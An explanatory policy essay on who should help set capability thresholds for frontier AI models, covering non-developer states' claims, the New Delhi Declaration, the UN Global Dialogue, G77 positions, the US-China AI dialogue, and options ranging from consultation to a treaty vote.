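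If the same principle applied to AI, the United States might have to ensure that someone assessed a model's dangers to other countries before its release. Argentina's stronger right to notice came from a treaty about the river, and no such treaty covers AI. The ruling did less for the public than for states, because the Court found that the agreements Argentina relied on didn't require consultation with the people near the mills. A state with a similar complaint about AI would struggle to bring a case against the United States or China, since neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

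Fairness is a separate argument for giving them a say. A developer's home state gets jobs, tax revenue and military advantages, while a poor country with weak hospitals might suffer badly from an engineered pandemic. The poor country's citizens can't vote out the officials who accepted that risk. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, claims that the countries most exposed to the consequences of AI have had the least say in its rules.

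States without frontier developers also have a claim to a say because they depend on foreign models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's findings that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most other countries can't quickly replace a model that Washington restricts. "It is never a good idea to have one option," Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said during the cut-off (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

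Access returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but the damage to trust may last longer. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares that damage to the reaction after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. Kerry reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 AI projects intended to make them more independent.

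States without frontier developers can claim a say because they depend on foreign models or because harm from those models can cross borders, and these two reasons can conflict. A government whose hospitals rely on an American model may want a looser threshold to keep the service, even if the model increases the risk of an attack.

### What these governments have said

India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). According to the summit's declaration, reprinted by NewsX (2026), "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration. CADE's *AI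 Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives a slightly higher total and describes the principles as voluntary, so the declaration doesn't oblige any country to consult another about a threshold.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

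Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The group's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and argues that its governance can't succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. The group wants money, technology and training so that more countries can develop and govern AI. It also wants AI to be safe and secure. But it asks for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", so many of its members would probably resist a binding global threshold, even one they had helped write.

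The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, took a similar position in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It objected to leaving the decisions to "a handful of large economies alone" and warned that developing countries may become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own data.

The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Governments can have this priority without being indifferent to catastrophe. A health ministry without reliable electricity has more urgent problems than a model's score on a virology test, and a country without evaluators can't do much with a seat in a discussion about evaluation.

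UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging, including that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four points includes a proposed capability threshold.

Some states are seeking influence through smaller groups instead. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission in July that brings leaders from countries including Nigeria, Namibia and Togo together with technology executives. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Many of its members want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads. Tanner and colleagues summarise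 a discussion in which participants noticed that few of the signatories were African and none were Western.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, are also talking to each other without other countries. In September 2026 they announced a channel for warning each other about incidents and a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November. The United States calls it a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither mentions a shared capability threshold.

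The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A common way of testing models would make it easier to agree on thresholds later.

They may need to agree on a different kind of threshold sooner. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. If they set the threshold at $1 billion in damage, a $300 million attack could be a disaster for a small country without triggering a notification, and that country might not be among those notified anyway.

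Two governments can agree faster than 163, and these two could enforce an agreement against most frontier developers. A threshold that reduced the risk of a pandemic would protect people in every country. But neither government has a mandate from those people, and both have reasons to tolerate risks abroad that they wouldn't tolerate at home. They might also agree to keep the most capable models for themselves.

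### From consultation to a treaty vote

A say can be much weaker than a vote.

| Form of say | What it lets outsiders do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give their views before the decision | The UN dialogue | Whoever sets the threshold can ignore them |
| Seats on panels | Help to assess the evidence | The UN scientific panel | Members serve as individuals and don't choose the threshold |
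| Right to reasons | Require an explanation of how a threshold takes account of them | None for AI thresholds | A bad decision can have a clear explanation |
| Right to object | Force a review and perhaps a delay | None for AI thresholds; Argentina had a treaty right to object to projects on the river | States could use it to gain unrelated concessions |
| Treaty vote | Share in the decision | The Chemical Weapons Convention | It needs the agreement of the states that have developers |

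Countries need money even to be consulted. Before the Geneva meeting, the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend (G77, April 2026). Countries also need experts to fill seats on panels, and a small country may not have them.

A right to reasons would take little effort and could begin without a treaty. The American government could publish how much weight it gave to harm and lost benefits abroad when it restricted a model. In the worked example, it would have to disclose that it had left out 90 units of harm, and other governments could object publicly. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, which would make those explanations easier to compare.

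A right to object is more powerful and needs more careful design. If 163 states could each veto a change to a threshold, and each independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one veto would be about 96%. If ten states had to object to force a review, the chance of a review would be well under 1%. That chance would be higher in practice because states coordinate, but requiring several objections would still prevent one government from holding up everyone else. A time limit on the review would prevent the objecting states from delaying the change indefinitely.

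A treaty vote gives outsiders the most control. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of which have never had chemical weapons, decide together which chemicals face the strictest controls. After an attempted murder in Britain with a Novichok nerve agent in 2018, three countries proposed adding such agents to those chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal. A limit on overall AI risk could take as long if it were set by treaty vote.

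### Would a wider say stall decisions or be ignored?

Critics could reasonably object that wider participation would produce years of meetings while models kept improving. Ministers from only 27 countries failed to agree on thresholds in Seoul. A global body would also include some governments that want access to models, some that fear them and some that mainly want to embarrass the United States or China.

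While negotiations stall, though, developers and their home governments keep using the thresholds they already have. Countries could therefore set an interim threshold quickly and consult more widely before its first review. It would have to expire unless renewed, because otherwise the states that wrote it would have little reason to hold the review.

The other objection is that the countries where developers are based would ignore anything the rest decided. The White House adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial without cooperation between the United States and China. A treaty that neither country joined would bind almost none of the companies that build frontier models.

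States without frontier developers have some leverage because developers want their customers. The EU can already restrict a model on its own market. A small country that threatened to do the same would probably lose the model, but a large group of countries with a common threshold could cost a developer enough revenue to change its decision. Some firms have turned to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, which gives Washington a reason to listen to foreign complaints about access.

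This leverage works better for securing access or safer products than for preventing catastrophe. A country that bans a dangerous model can keep its own hospitals and businesses from using it, but an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against them. Protection from that attacker depends on the state where the developer is based, so other countries will need that state's agreement no matter how many of them vote for a stricter threshold.
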